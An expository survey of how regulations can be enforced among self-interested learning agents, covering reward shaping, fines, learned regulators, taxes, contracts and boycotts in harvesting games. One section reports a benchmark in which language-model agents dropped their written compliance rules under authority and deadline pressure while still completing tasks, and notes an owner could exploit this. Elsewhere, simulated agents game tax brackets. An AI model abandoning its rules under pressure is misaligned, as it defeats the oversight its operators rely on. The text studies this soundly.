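Agents in a Markov game collect their rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards fade. They tested groups of five in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, and ordinary learners failed to cooperate. When all five agents had a guilt penalty for being ahead of others, two cleaned consistently and the group's harvest was large. The penalty arrives immediately, long before a shortage of apples would, which makes the harm easier to learn from, and delaying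 the penalty removed the benefit.

Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, where the group must avoid overharvesting. Envy worked much better because it led agents to fine those who overharvested, though at great expense.

Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", since cooperation required a group of only guilty agents. The quota game shows one reason. If the other harvester violates, a guilty one gets 1 by complying and 2 by violating. It isn't ahead in either case, so guilt doesn't stop it from violating. This at least gives the other owner a reason to build a guilty harvester too, because a guiltless one would provoke violation in return, leaving both with 2 instead of 3.

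In a larger group this protection can disappear. Suppose each of five harvesters gets 3 by complying and 5 by violating, whatever the others do. Four of them have a guilt parameter of β = 1.5, and the fifth has β = 0 and violates. If one of the four also violated, it would be 2 units ahead of each of the three remaining compliers, and its utility would be 5 − (1.5/4) × 6 = 2.75. Complying gives it 3, so it continues to comply, and the violator keeps its 5.

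### The diminishing reward

Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, wanted strong agents to leave something for weak ones without having to monitor them. In their design, an agent learns from a "mental reward" that shrinks when it has recently collected a lot:

$$R'(s_t, a_t, I_t) = R(s_t, a_t) \times F(I_t), \qquad I_t = \sum_{i=1}^{W} R(s_{t-i}, a_{t-i}).$$

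Here *R* is the actual reward, *I*<sub>*t*</sub> is the total over the previous *W* steps, and *F* determines how quickly the value falls. One version of *F* is exponential, $F = e^{-I_t/\tau}$. Another is a step function, which leaves the reward unchanged up to a threshold τ and sets it to zero above that. A third, the negative step, gives −1 above the threshold, as in the later regulation on reward functions.

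With *W* = 3 and τ = 2, a robot that picks an apple at every step receives these mental rewards:

| Step | Apples in the previous three steps | Exponential | Step function | Negative step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.22 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.22 | 0 | −1 |

Under the step function, the robot does better to rest at step 4. The total for the previous three steps then falls to 2, and the next apple has its full value again. By resting every fourth step, the robot collects six apples in eight steps and values all six, whereas a robot that never rests collects eight and values only three. The negative step is stricter. As written, it gives −1 even if the robot rests at step 4, so to avoid the penalty the robot can collect at most two apples in any three steps.

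The design needs no information about other agents and works with most learning algorithms. In a version of Gathering on a 5 by 5 grid, the stronger agent could move two squares at a time and the weaker agent only one. The weaker agent collected much more with the design than without it, though the stronger agent still had the larger share, as Sun and colleagues intended. The total harvest tended to fall because a new apple grew only after an agent took the old one. When apples were scarce, the design made little difference, because the stronger agent rarely collected enough to reach the threshold.

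### Why a self-interested owner would refuse

Would the owner of a strong agent install this reward function? In their 2019 paper, Sun and colleagues conclude that it has no incentive to. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The design benefits the group.
2. It lowers the return of a strong agent that adopts it.
3. The more the others hold back, the more a strong agent gains by refusing.
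4. The owner cares only about its agent's return and is free to choose the design.

The first premise has the weakest support. The 2018 experiments show a benefit to weaker agents, but not to the total harvest. In the 2019 experiment, the strong agent's restraint made almost no difference to the weaker ones. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this premise, which only explains why anyone would regret the refusal.

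The second premise clearly holds in the 2019 experiment, where adopting the design reduced the strong agent's return by about a fifth. Weak agents seldom collect enough to reach the threshold, so they lose little by adopting the design. Owners of strong agents therefore have the most reason to refuse it, and they are the ones the rule is meant to restrain.

That experiment can't test the third premise because the other four agents always complied. The payoff table for the ten-agent quota game gives the premise some indirect support. An agent gained 206.9 apples by violating if the other uncommitted agent complied, and 166.8 if the other agent also violated. If the same holds for reward functions, each owner who adopts the design makes refusal more attractive to the next. Unlike guilt, the diminishing reward doesn't protect against this, because it depends only on what the agent itself has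 collected. But refusal can benefit an owner even if the third premise is false, just as violation benefited the agent in both cases here.

One objection to the fourth premise is that developers, the law or platforms could require the design, leaving the owner no choice. Whether this works depends on who imposes the requirement.

A developer can install the design in every robot it builds, which is enough if it builds all of them, but it may not want to. In the 2019 experiment, the five agents together collected about 4,072 apples when all complied and 4,292 when the strong one refused. Even a single owner of all five would therefore prefer the refusal, unless it cared about how the apples were distributed or about something the count doesn't measure.

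A legal requirement can work if an inspector can check how each robot was trained and keep unapproved robots out. This seems feasible for cars that need a licence to use a country's roads, but much less so for fishing fleets from countries that never agreed to the rule. A platform can block a fourth apple, but it normally has no access to the reward function, so it can limit behaviour but cannot impose the design itself.

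If one of these authorities exists, using it is probably the best option, because the first or second condition then no longer holds and the harder problem of enforcement without an authority doesn't arise.

### Instructions under pressure

A developer who is free to require compliance still has to get the agents to comply. Developers commonly give language model agents rules as written instructions. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents follow such instructions when they conflict with completing a task.

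Their benchmark, MAC-Bench, contains 847 rules that a program can check, drawn from sources such as European and Chinese data protection law and standard security guidelines. AI agents turned these rules into 4,128 scenarios and built the databases, servers and file systems for them. In a typical task, an agent has to produce a salary report for a department. Every tested agent had a "Compliance Charter" in its instructions, but the requests also pressured it, for example with a tight deadline or a claim that the request came from the chief executive. An auditor, either a program or another language model, then checked the full record of the agent's actions against the rules.

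Zhao and colleagues measured task success and compliance separately. The compliance rate is 100% minus the average share of applicable rules broken, with more serious rules weighted more heavily. A rate of 35% therefore doesn't mean that an agent broke a rule in 65% of its tasks. These are the results, in per cent, for the six models that they also tested without pressure:

| Model | Compliance, no pressure | Compliance, authority | Compliance, authority and urgency | Task success, authority and urgency |
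|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 62.1 | 38.5 | 96.8 |
| Claude-3.5 | 99.2 | 78.5 | 45.6 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1 | 35.6 | 22.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.0 | 42.8 | 25.1 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.3 | 30.1 | 19.8 | 93.9 |

Under the combined pressure, the twelve models tested had task success rates from 81.5% to 98.2% and compliance rates from 18.2% to 52.1%. Their near-perfect compliance without pressure suggests that they could follow the rules but abandoned them when the rules interfered with the task.

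Compliance also depended on how developers organised the agents. With GPT-4o and the same charter, compliance was 38.5% when a coordinator divided the work among several agents, and 72.1% when a single agent alternated between written reasoning and actions. Task success was lower for the single agent, at 88.5% against 96.8%. Zhao and colleagues think that agents with only a small part of the task lose sight of the overall policy. This is plausible, but the set-ups also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

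The benchmark is only indirect evidence about self-interested learners, because its agents had no harvest of their own to gain and instead faced an order that contradicted their instructions. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the results show a weakness in any requirement that an inspector checks only on paper. An owner could install the charter as required and then send its agents urgent orders that lead them to ignore it.

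## Fines, regulators and contracts that change the payoffs

An authority that cannot dictate how owners build or instruct their agents may still be able to charge the owners for what the agents do. The agents keep all their options and still pursue their own returns, but a violation now costs something. Fines, taxes and binding contracts work this way. They meet three of the four conditions for regulation enforcement but fail the second, because somebody has power over the payoffs.

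### A fine in the quota game

Suppose an authority detects every violation of the quota, never punishes a complier by mistake, and charges each violator a fine *F*. The quota game then has these payoffs:

| | Comply | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 − *F* |
| **Violate** | 5 − *F*, 1 | 2 − *F*, 2 − *F* |

With a fine of *F*, a harvester facing a complier gets 5 − *F* by violating and 3 by complying, so a fine of 2 removes the gain. A harvester facing a violator gets 2 − *F* by violating and 1 by complying, so a fine of 1 is enough. These fines equal the greed and the fear, respectively, in the original game.

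If the fine is below 1, violation remains dominant and the fine only lowers both harvesters' payoffs. At *F* = 0.5, each gets 1.5 instead of 2. If the fine is 2 or more, compliance is a best response to either choice by the other harvester. At exactly 2, a harvester facing a complier gets 3 whether it complies or violates, so mutual compliance is only a weak equilibrium. Above 2, compliance is strictly dominant.

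Fines between 1 and 2 have a less obvious effect. At *F* = 1.5, a harvester facing a complier gets 3.5 by violating and 3 by complying, and one facing a violator gets 0.5 by violating and 1 by complying. Each does best to do the opposite of the other, so there are two strict equilibria, and exactly one harvester violates in each. (In a third equilibrium, which is weak, both choose at random and violate with probability 2 − *F*, here one half.)

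Such a fine stops only one of the two harvesters from violating, and it leaves that harvester worse off than it would be without the fine. That harvester gets 1, whereas each got 2 when both violated. The other still violates and gets 3.5 after paying the fine. The payoffs don't determine which harvester ends up in which position, so an owner who commits to violating first has an advantage.

Sun and colleagues' ten-agent game has the same structure, because an uncommitted agent gained more by violating when the other uncommitted agent complied (206.9 apples) than when it also violated (166.8). If an authority fined each violator 190 apples per episode, one of the two would still violate and keep 745.0 apples after the fine, while the other would comply and get 677.4. Both would have a clear reason to comply only if the fine exceeded 206.9 apples.

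The fine would still be necessary if the agents had better learning algorithms. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with two roads. The first always takes an hour, and the second takes a fraction of an hour equal to the share of drivers who use it. The average trip is shortest, at 0.75 hours, when half the drivers take each road. But the second road is faster unless everybody uses it, so self-interested drivers all end up there and spend an hour. Closing this gap requires a toll on the second road. A toll equivalent to half an hour of travel would be enough, because when half the drivers used that road, its travel time and toll would add up to the hour that the first road takes.

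### A regulator that learns

An authority that knew the payoffs of the quota game could set the fine above 2. But it may not know what each agent gains by violating, or what quota the stock can bear. In *Centralized norm enforcement in mixed-motive multiagent reinforcement learning*, Cheang, Brandão and Sichman let a regulator learn both the quota and the fine by reinforcement learning. They designed this for systems whose agents cannot safely punish one another, such as self-driving cars on a shared road. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman then refined the model, which they call a norm-enhanced Markov game.

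In both studies, five players take turns drawing on a common stock *R*, up to 1,500 units at a time. After each round, the stock grows by 0.3*R*(1 − *R*/50,000). Growth is fastest at *R* = 25,000, where it yields 3,750 units per round, or 750 per player. The system learns as follows:

1. At the start of a period, the regulator observes the stock and how its regrowth has compared with consumption. It then adjusts the norm, which consists of a limit *l* on what a player may take per turn and a fine multiplier λ.
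2. The norm becomes part of the state that the players observe. If *S* is the set of states in the original game and Φ is the set of possible norms, the players' set of states is *S* × Φ. A player can therefore learn to take 300 units under one limit and 700 under another, without any special machinery for reasoning about norms.
3. The players act for *m* steps in total. A player that takes *c* units when the limit is lower pays a fine of (*c* − *l*)(λ + 1), and it learns from what it has left. This is the inner loop.
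4. At the end of the period, the regulator receives the sum of all the players' rewards as its own reward, updates its policy, and sets the next norm. This is the outer loop.

If $r_j^i$ is the reward of player *i* at its *j*-th turn in the period, the regulator's reward is

$$R_r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_j r_j^i.$$

The regulator learns to lower the limit when the stock is low, because a depleted stock leaves the players, and therefore the regulator, with less later. It gains nothing from punishing violators as such. The regulator learns its rule, whereas Sun and colleagues take theirs as given.

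After the fine, a violator is left with *c* − (*c* − *l*)(λ + 1) = *l* − λ(*c* − *l*). With a limit of 500 and λ = 0.5, a player that takes 700 keeps 400, which is 100 less than if it had obeyed the limit. Any multiplier above zero makes the fine larger than the gain from the violation, so violations are unprofitable as long as the regulator catches every violator, as it did in these experiments.

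*A Centralized Norm Synthesis and Norm Enforcement Framework* (Cheang, 2023) reports that, over ten training runs, the players took an average of 21,252 units per episode without a regulator, about as much as the stock contained at the start. With a regulator that could change the norm every 100 steps, they took an average of 512,459. They could take 750,000 if the stock grew at its maximum rate in all 200 rounds of an episode.

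To test how the severity of fines affects the outcome, Cheang and colleagues fixed the multiplier at one of four values and let the regulator set only the limit. The last column below follows from the other two results, since dividing the fines by λ + 1 gives the amount players took above the limit.

| Fine multiplier λ | Units taken per episode | Units left after fines | Units taken above the limit |
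|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 324,032 | 229,781 | 62,834 (19%) |
| 1 | 414,934 | 370,120 | 22,407 (5%) |
| 2 | 507,438 | 463,129 | 14,770 (3%) |
| 3 | 531,076 | 524,033 | 1,761 (0.3%) |

All four multipliers make compliance the best choice at each step, so a calculation of best responses would predict no difference between them. But the players had to learn by trial and error that exceeding the limit left them worse off, and Cheang and colleagues suggest that larger fines gave them a stronger signal. Compliance improved greatly, but the effect on total consumption is less certain because the standard deviation between runs was around 250,000 for the two lowest multipliers. The difference between multipliers of 2 and 3 is well within the variation between runs, and nobody has tested higher ones in this game. Letting the regulator set the multiplier brought no noticeable gain.

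The five players also shared a single policy, so one agent could hardly have specialised in breaking the rules while the rest complied, as can happen in the quota game.

More frequent changes to the norm seemed to help. Total consumption was 609,520 when the regulator acted every 50 steps, 512,459 at 100 steps, 378,015 at 200 and 271,586 at 500. A regulator that acts rarely has fewer chances to learn and may act too late to prevent the stock from collapsing. But the figure for 50 steps comes from episode 4,000, after which consumption fell by about a third. That drop would leave consumption near 410,000, below the result for 100 steps, so the advantage of very frequent changes may not last.

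Frequent changes can also do harm. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models play both a tax planner and the workers it taxes. Changing the taxes every 5 or 10 steps kept welfare below 65% of the optimum because the workers had too little time to adapt. The best frequency presumably depends on how quickly agents adapt and how quickly things go wrong without intervention.

Some evidence suggests that severity matters to language models too. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) created 10,000 agents with personal profiles based on national statistics and had each choose between two legal options and a crime, such as shoplifting. Many more agents chose the crime when told that people rarely got into trouble for it, and fewer did as the threatened punishment grew harsher. The agents only read about punishments and never experienced one, so the result doesn't show how models learn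 from paying a fine.

### A learned tax

A tax changes agents' payoffs without forbidding any action. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy where four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. Each agent maximises its own utility, which rises with its after-tax income and falls with the work it does. The planner sets the rate for each income bracket at the start of every tax year, and all agents receive an equal share of the revenue. The planner can observe trades but not how skilled each agent is. It maximises a measure of social welfare, such as productivity multiplied by equality.

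The planner and the agents all learn, so each side keeps changing the conditions for the other. Zheng and colleagues therefore exposed the agents to random taxes first, which taught them to respond to a wide range of rates before the planner began optimising. Compared with a well-known tax formula by the economist Saez, the learned taxes raised the product of productivity and equality by 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten.

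The agents also learned to game the taxes. High earners moved income from one tax year to another so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets. This broke no rule, but they paid less tax than if they had earned the same amount every year. The planner still did better than the Saez formula.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of the tax policies depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on agents having only the responses included in the simulation. For example, the agents cannot hide income, which real taxpayers would consider doing. Zheng and colleagues warn that their results are not ready for use in real-world policy.

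### Contracts between the agents

Agents can also agree to change their own payoffs. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract before the game starts. The contract transfers reward between agents depending on what they do, and it takes effect only if everyone accepts it.

The first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −1 if they comply and −2 if they violate, while a lone violator gets 0 and the complier gets −3. Under the contract, a violator pays the other player 1.5. A lone violator then gets −1.5, which is worse than the −1 from complying. The complier also gets −1.5, which is better than the −2 from violating too. Compliance is now the dominant strategy, and both players prefer to sign because they each get −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

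A transfer of 1.5 would be too small in the quota game, just as a fine of 1.5 is. One harvester would still violate and get 3.5, although the complier would receive the payment and get 2.5 instead of 1. A transfer of 2.5 would make compliance dominant.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if every agent observes the full state, only one agent can propose a contract, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total return. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onwards, even a state that the agents never reach. The result can fail if several agents can propose contracts.

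It also doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits, because a contract can include a payment for signing. In the quota game, the proposer could demand 1 unit from the other harvester. The other would then get 2, the same as without a contract, and the proposer would get 4.

In experiments with two, four and eight learning agents, contracts led to full cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, while agents without contracts settled on mutual violation. Christoffersen and colleagues also tested a version of Harvest in which agents could agree to pay for each apple they took from a sparse area, similar to a conservation rule with a fine. However, the researchers wrote the contract terms by hand, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

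Agents will not sign a contract that makes them worse off, so contracts cannot enforce every regulation. For instance, in Sun and colleagues' experiment with the diminishing reward, the four weaker agents could together offer the strong agent at most 2.8 apples for its restraint. The strong agent would refuse, because it lost about 223 apples by holding back. An authority could still enforce the rule with a fine, which doesn't require the strong agent's consent.

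Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had language models negotiate their own contracts. Two copies of a model each try to cross a small board of coloured squares, paying for each move with a chip of the right colour, and they often need chips that the other player holds. Without contracts, players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but they broke an average of 32% of these promises. When a program enforced the contracts they had negotiated, the average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

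Whether contracts helped depended on their form. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in 79% of games when a program enforced the contract, 61% without a contract, and 46% when the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at each turn. Players made fewer additional trades under the ordinary-language contracts, often citing the contract as a reason not to trade, although on average it didn't cover all the moves they needed. Wyse and colleagues tested six models, mostly with one game per board. They always paired a model with a copy of itself, so their results may not carry over to contracts between different companies' agents.

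### What the enforcer needs

All these approaches need somebody with the power to collect, information about what the agents did, and an objective.

| | Power | Information | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed fine** | Take the fine from violators | Who violated | Compliance with a given rule |
| **Learned regulator** | Take fines and change the limit | What each player took and the state of the stock | The players' total reward |
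| **Learned tax** | Collect and redistribute income | What each agent earned | A chosen measure of social welfare |
| **Contract** | Transfer reward between the parties | Whatever the contract makes payments depend on | Carrying out the agreed terms |

An enforcer can learn some of the information it needs. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), a planner doesn't know the agents' costs and has to choose payments that reveal them while steering behaviour. The planner in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) taxes four learning agents without seeing how skilled they are. But an enforcer also has to observe the conduct it taxes or fines. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the taxes and subsidies depend on each agent's own action. If an enforcer misses half of all violations, it has to double the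 fine to have the same average effect.

The power to collect fines and other payments is easy to overlook because simulations provide it automatically. Christoffersen and colleagues note that agents in their model cannot break a contract, since signing it directly changes their rewards. In Wyse and colleagues' game, a player that cannot make a payment required by an enforced contract immediately scores zero. Outside a simulation, an agent may own nothing that can be taken. Wyse and colleagues observe that people can create and shut down AI agents at will, so a fine would probably work only if the owner had to pay it.

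The enforcer's objective can also be a problem. In their first paper, Cheang and colleagues ask what would happen if the regulator's designer had bad incentives, since the regulator could use its norms and sanctions to make everyone worse off. Agents cannot veto a fine, although they may be able to reject an unfair contract.

These approaches need an enforcer, and a suitable one often exists. A platform can deduct fines from a seller's balance, an exchange can require deposits from its members, and a state can fine the owner of a self-driving car. These enforcers don't need access to the agents' policies or reward functions, or to rely on designers to build considerate agents.

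The approaches fail where no such body has jurisdiction, as with fishing fleets on the high seas whose countries recognise no common authority. Contracts also need such a body, because parties who sign voluntarily may still have to be forced to comply. Two fleets could agree that whichever broke the quota would pay the other 2.5 units, and both would expect to gain from the agreement. But if one overfished and refused to pay, the other would need a court with power over both. Without one, they are back in the original quota game, where breaking the quota is the dominant strategy.

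## Boycott by the compliant majority

Sun and colleagues propose that compliant agents punish violators themselves. The researchers considered police agents, but a central authority would have to deploy them, and their cost would grow with the population. Compliant agents are already in the orchard and, by assumption, outnumber the violators. They can punish a violator by getting to the apples before it does, though they can't reprogram it or confiscate its harvest.

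A detector labels each agent as compliant or violating. The compliant agents then learn from an altered reward that favours keeping apples away from labelled violators, which Sun and colleagues call boycotting reward shaping. Harvesters in this game have no dealings with each other to break off, so boycotting here means acting to reduce a detected violator's reward, even if that may reduce one's own.

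### The boycotting reward

Let $D_t(j)$ be the detector's label for agent *j* at step *t*, which is 1 for a violator and 0 for a compliant agent. If $R_i$ is the ordinary reward of agent *i* and there are *N* agents, a compliant agent learns from

$$R_i'(s_t, a_t) = R_i(s_t, a_t) - B \times \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} D_t(j)\, R_j(s_t, a_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} D_t(j)}.$$

The fraction is the average reward of the labelled agents in this step. The boycotting ratio *B* is the weight a boycotting agent gives to lowering that average relative to raising its own reward. With *B* = 0, the agent optimizes only for its own apples.

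For example, suppose there is one labelled violator, about to pick five apples from a tree. A compliant agent nearby can pick three apples from another tree, or it can go to the violator's tree and pick two, which leaves the violator with three. Its altered reward is 3 − 5*B* in the first case and 2 − 3*B* in the second:

| Boycotting ratio *B* | Pick three elsewhere | Pick two at the violator's tree |
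|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −7 | −4 |

Below *B* = 0.5, the agent leaves the violator alone. Above 0.5, it gives up one apple to deprive the violator of two. The negative numbers appear only in the reward the agent learns from, and it still collects two or three apples in this step.

The formula is undefined when the detector labels nobody, because both sums are then zero. Sun and colleagues don't say how they handle this case. The natural convention is to set the whole boycott term to zero, so that agents harvest for themselves until somebody breaks the rule. The return from universal compliance then doesn't depend on *B*. Sun and colleagues compare every boycott with the same figure for universal compliance, which only makes sense under a convention like this one.

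The agents learn the tactics of the boycott themselves. Each agent observes the detector's labels, so a single policy can treat labelled and unlabelled agents differently. Each agent also observes the positions of all the other agents and apples, which lets it learn which trees a violator is likely to visit next. The only other information it needs is how much the violators collect. Sun and colleagues assume that agents can see this because they all draw on the same resource.

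### The harvesting experiments

All three experiments take place on a 20 by 20 grid with apple trees. In each step, an agent can move up to three squares or gather apples from a neighbouring square. This accounts for all 33 available actions, since 29 squares lie within a distance of three, counting the agent's own, and four are adjacent. Agents therefore have no action for attacking each other, such as the beam in Gathering. A boycotter can hurt a violator only by taking apples the violator would otherwise have taken, or perhaps by getting in its way.

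The agents learned independently using Double Dueling DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks. "Double" means that one network picks the best next action and another estimates its value, which reduces overestimates. "Dueling" means that the network estimates separately how good a situation is and how much each action adds. Sun and colleagues chose this method because it converged faster in their game than two alternatives. The agents learned from only the 5,000 most recent steps, or about five episodes, so that their training data reflected the other agents' recent behaviour.

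Training lasted 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Sun and colleagues then averaged the results over 100 episodes. They fixed in advance which agents would comply and which would violate, so no agent switched. The results come from the longer version of their paper, while the version in the 2019 conference proceedings is a three-page abstract with the formula and no results.

### Five equal agents and a quota

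In the first experiment, five equally capable agents play the quota game, and one of them breaks the rule. A simple check of how much each agent collects detects the violator without error. The last column compares the violator's return with the 984.7 apples it would get by complying.

| Boycotting ratio *B* | Each compliant agent | Violator | Violator's gain from violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976.0 | 1,063.3 | +78.6 |
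| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 | +29.2 |
| 1.0 | 949.5 | 891.7 | −93.0 |
| 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 | −113.0 |
| 2.0 | 909.9 | 818.0 | −166.7 |

A boycott at *B* = 0.5 is too weak, since the violator still gains 29.2 apples. At *B* = 1.0 the violator loses 93.0, which meets the goal of regulation enforcement. The threshold lies between the two, at about 0.6 if the violator's return falls linearly.

The violator's apple total probably doesn't fall in a straight line as *B* rises. Raising *B* from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced the total by 122.2 apples, but raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced it by only another 20.0. The one-step example suggests a possible reason: a boycotter switches to a different action once *B* passes a certain value, and further increases make no difference until *B* reaches the next such value. But random differences between training runs could produce the same unevenness, and Sun and colleagues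 don't report how much their results vary.

The compliant agents learned the behavior the altered reward was designed to produce. If the violator carries its label for nearly the whole episode, a compliant agent's total altered reward at *B* = 1 is roughly its own apples minus the violator's. This total would have been 976.0 − 1,063.3 = −87.3 without the boycott and was 949.5 − 891.7 = 57.8 with it, even though each compliant agent collected 26.5 fewer apples.

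At *B* = 1, the boycott reduced the violator's harvest by 171.6 apples and the combined harvest of the four compliant agents by 106. Sun and colleagues attribute the second decline to the compliant agents' objective, which no longer matches their own harvest. For example, an agent that follows a violator around has less time to look for the nearest full tree.

### A stronger violator

The second experiment tests the boycott on the diminishing reward. The four compliant agents are weak and need two steps to collect five apples, while the strong violator needs only one step. A simple rule can't identify this violation, so Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on sequences of rewards and report high accuracy. The last column again compares the violator's return with the 887.2 apples it would get by complying.

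| Boycotting ratio *B* | Each weak, compliant agent | Strong violator | Violator's gain from violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 795.5 | 1,110.0 | +222.8 |
| 0.5 | 791.2 | 1,045.0 | +157.8 |
| 1.0 | 777.8 | 969.0 | +81.8 |
| 1.5 | 762.2 | 869.6 | −17.6 |
| 2.0 | 703.1 | 859.6 | −27.6 |

The boycott now has to reach *B* = 1.5 before the violator collects fewer apples than it would by complying, and the difference is then only 17.6 apples, or about 2%. Raising *B* to 2.0 makes the violator lose only 10.0 more apples, while the four weak agents together lose another 236.4.

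Sun and colleagues explain the higher threshold by the violator's greater strength. The two experiments show that this strength matters mostly because it increases the gain from breaking the rule. The strong violator stood to gain 222.8 apples, compared with 78.6 for the violator in the first experiment. The boycott was also somewhat less effective against the strong violator, taking 141.0 apples from it at *B* = 1, compared with 171.6 in the first experiment. But a loss of 141.0 apples would still have been more than enough to outweigh the first violator's gain.

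The regulation may also have discouraged compliant agents from boycotting. Under the diminishing reward, a compliant agent that is already above the threshold gets −1 for taking another apple. If the boycott term is added to this, the agent gets −1 + *B* for taking an apple that the violator would otherwise have had, which is better than resting only if *B* is above 1. An agent below the threshold gets 1 + *B* for the same apple, so it still benefits from taking it. Sun and colleagues don't say how the two altered rewards combine, so this explanation is only a possibility.

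In discussing the second experiment, the paper reports that the gap between the strong agent and the weak ones grows from 81.0 to 314.5 apples when the strong agent violates. The first number is a small arithmetical error, since the paper's own figures give 887.2 − 796.2 = 91.0. The second is correct. The error doesn't affect the argument that the strong agent's violation greatly widens the gap.

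With the boycott in place at *B* = 1.5, the violator still collects 107.4 apples more than each weak agent, and the weak agents have fewer than they had before the boycott. They would benefit only if the strong agent complied to avoid a boycott, and even then each would gain less than one apple.

### Payoff tables for two of ten agents

The third experiment is the ten-agent quota game, in which eight agents always comply. Sun and colleagues trained the agents separately for each combination of what the other two do. Without a boycott, the payoff table for those two is:

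| | Comply | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 728.1, 728.1 | 677.4, 935.0 |
| **Violate** | 935.0, 677.4 | 844.2, 844.2 |

Mutual violation is the only equilibrium, and both agents do better there than if both complied, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. The table also fails Leibo and colleagues' requirement that mutual compliance yield more in total than one-sided violation, because mutual compliance yields 1,456.2 apples and one-sided violation yields 1,612.4. Sun and colleagues accept that a regulation enforcement problem need not be a social dilemma.

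Any harm that justifies the quota must therefore fall on somebody or something not included in the table. New trees replace dead ones in this game, so the loss of sustainability that Sun and colleagues mention would have to occur after the episode or in a different orchard.

The other eight agents are a better candidate. Sun and colleagues don't report their returns, but one can estimate them for the case of a single violator, because the one free agent that complies is as capable as the eight and follows the same rule. If each of these nine collects about 677.4 apples, the whole group collects 935.0 + 9 × 677.4 = 7,031.6, compared with 7,281.0 when all ten comply. On this estimate, a violator gains 206.9 apples and the other nine lose a combined 456.3. The quota would then protect the group after all, at least against a lone violator. The evidence for this is weak, because in the first experiment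 a single violation slightly raised the total harvest of the five agents.

With a boycott at *B* = 2, the table becomes:

| | Comply | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 728.1, 728.1 | 683.1, 481.0 |
| **Violate** | 481.0, 683.1 | 677.8, 677.8 |

**Both comply.** Nobody is labelled, so no one can be boycotted, and the payoffs are exactly the same as before. Sun and colleagues presumably reused the earlier result, since separate training runs would be unlikely to agree so closely.

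When one agent violates, the boycott cuts its return by almost half, from 935.0 to 481.0. An agent whose counterpart complies now loses 247.1 apples by violating, where it used to gain 206.9. The complier's return barely changes, from 677.4 to 683.1. This is surprising because a boycott at the same ratio in the first experiment reduced each compliant agent's return by 66.1 apples.

**Both violate.** Each violator gets 677.8 instead of 844.2. If one of them complied instead, it would get 683.1, which is 5.3 apples more.

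Compliance is therefore strictly dominant in the second table, so mutual compliance is the only equilibrium. Sun and colleagues say their method "transfers" the equilibrium from mutual violation to mutual compliance. The two agents each lose 116.1 apples in this shift.

### A margin of 5.3 apples

Sun and colleagues claim that compliance is the dominant strategy. Compliance earns 247.1 more apples than violation against a complier, but only 5.3 more, or less than 1%, against a violator. They give no error bars for either difference.

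Part of the error comes from averaging over a limited number of episodes. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) describes what such averages can guarantee. If every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, then at an equilibrium of the estimated table no player could really gain more than 2ε by changing strategy. For payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with *n* independent samples for each of *K* payoffs, the chance that all the estimates are this accurate is at least

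$$\left(1 - 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}\right)^{K}.$$

A table for two players with two strategies each has *K* = 8 payoffs. Suppose an agent's return could vary from episode to episode over a range of 1,000 apples. With 100 episodes per cell, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that each estimate is within about 170 apples of the true value, which would leave even the 247.1 margin in doubt. A difference of 5.3 requires estimates within 2.65 apples, which would take roughly 409,000 episodes per cell. The guarantee is extremely conservative because it holds however the returns are distributed.

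A more standard calculation gives more support to the large margin but not to the small one. The difference between two averages of 100 episodes is hard to tell from chance if it is less than about twice its standard error. A difference of 5.3 apples falls below that threshold if the standard deviation between episodes exceeds roughly 20 apples. A spread of that size seems quite likely, given that returns are near 680 and trees reappear in random places.

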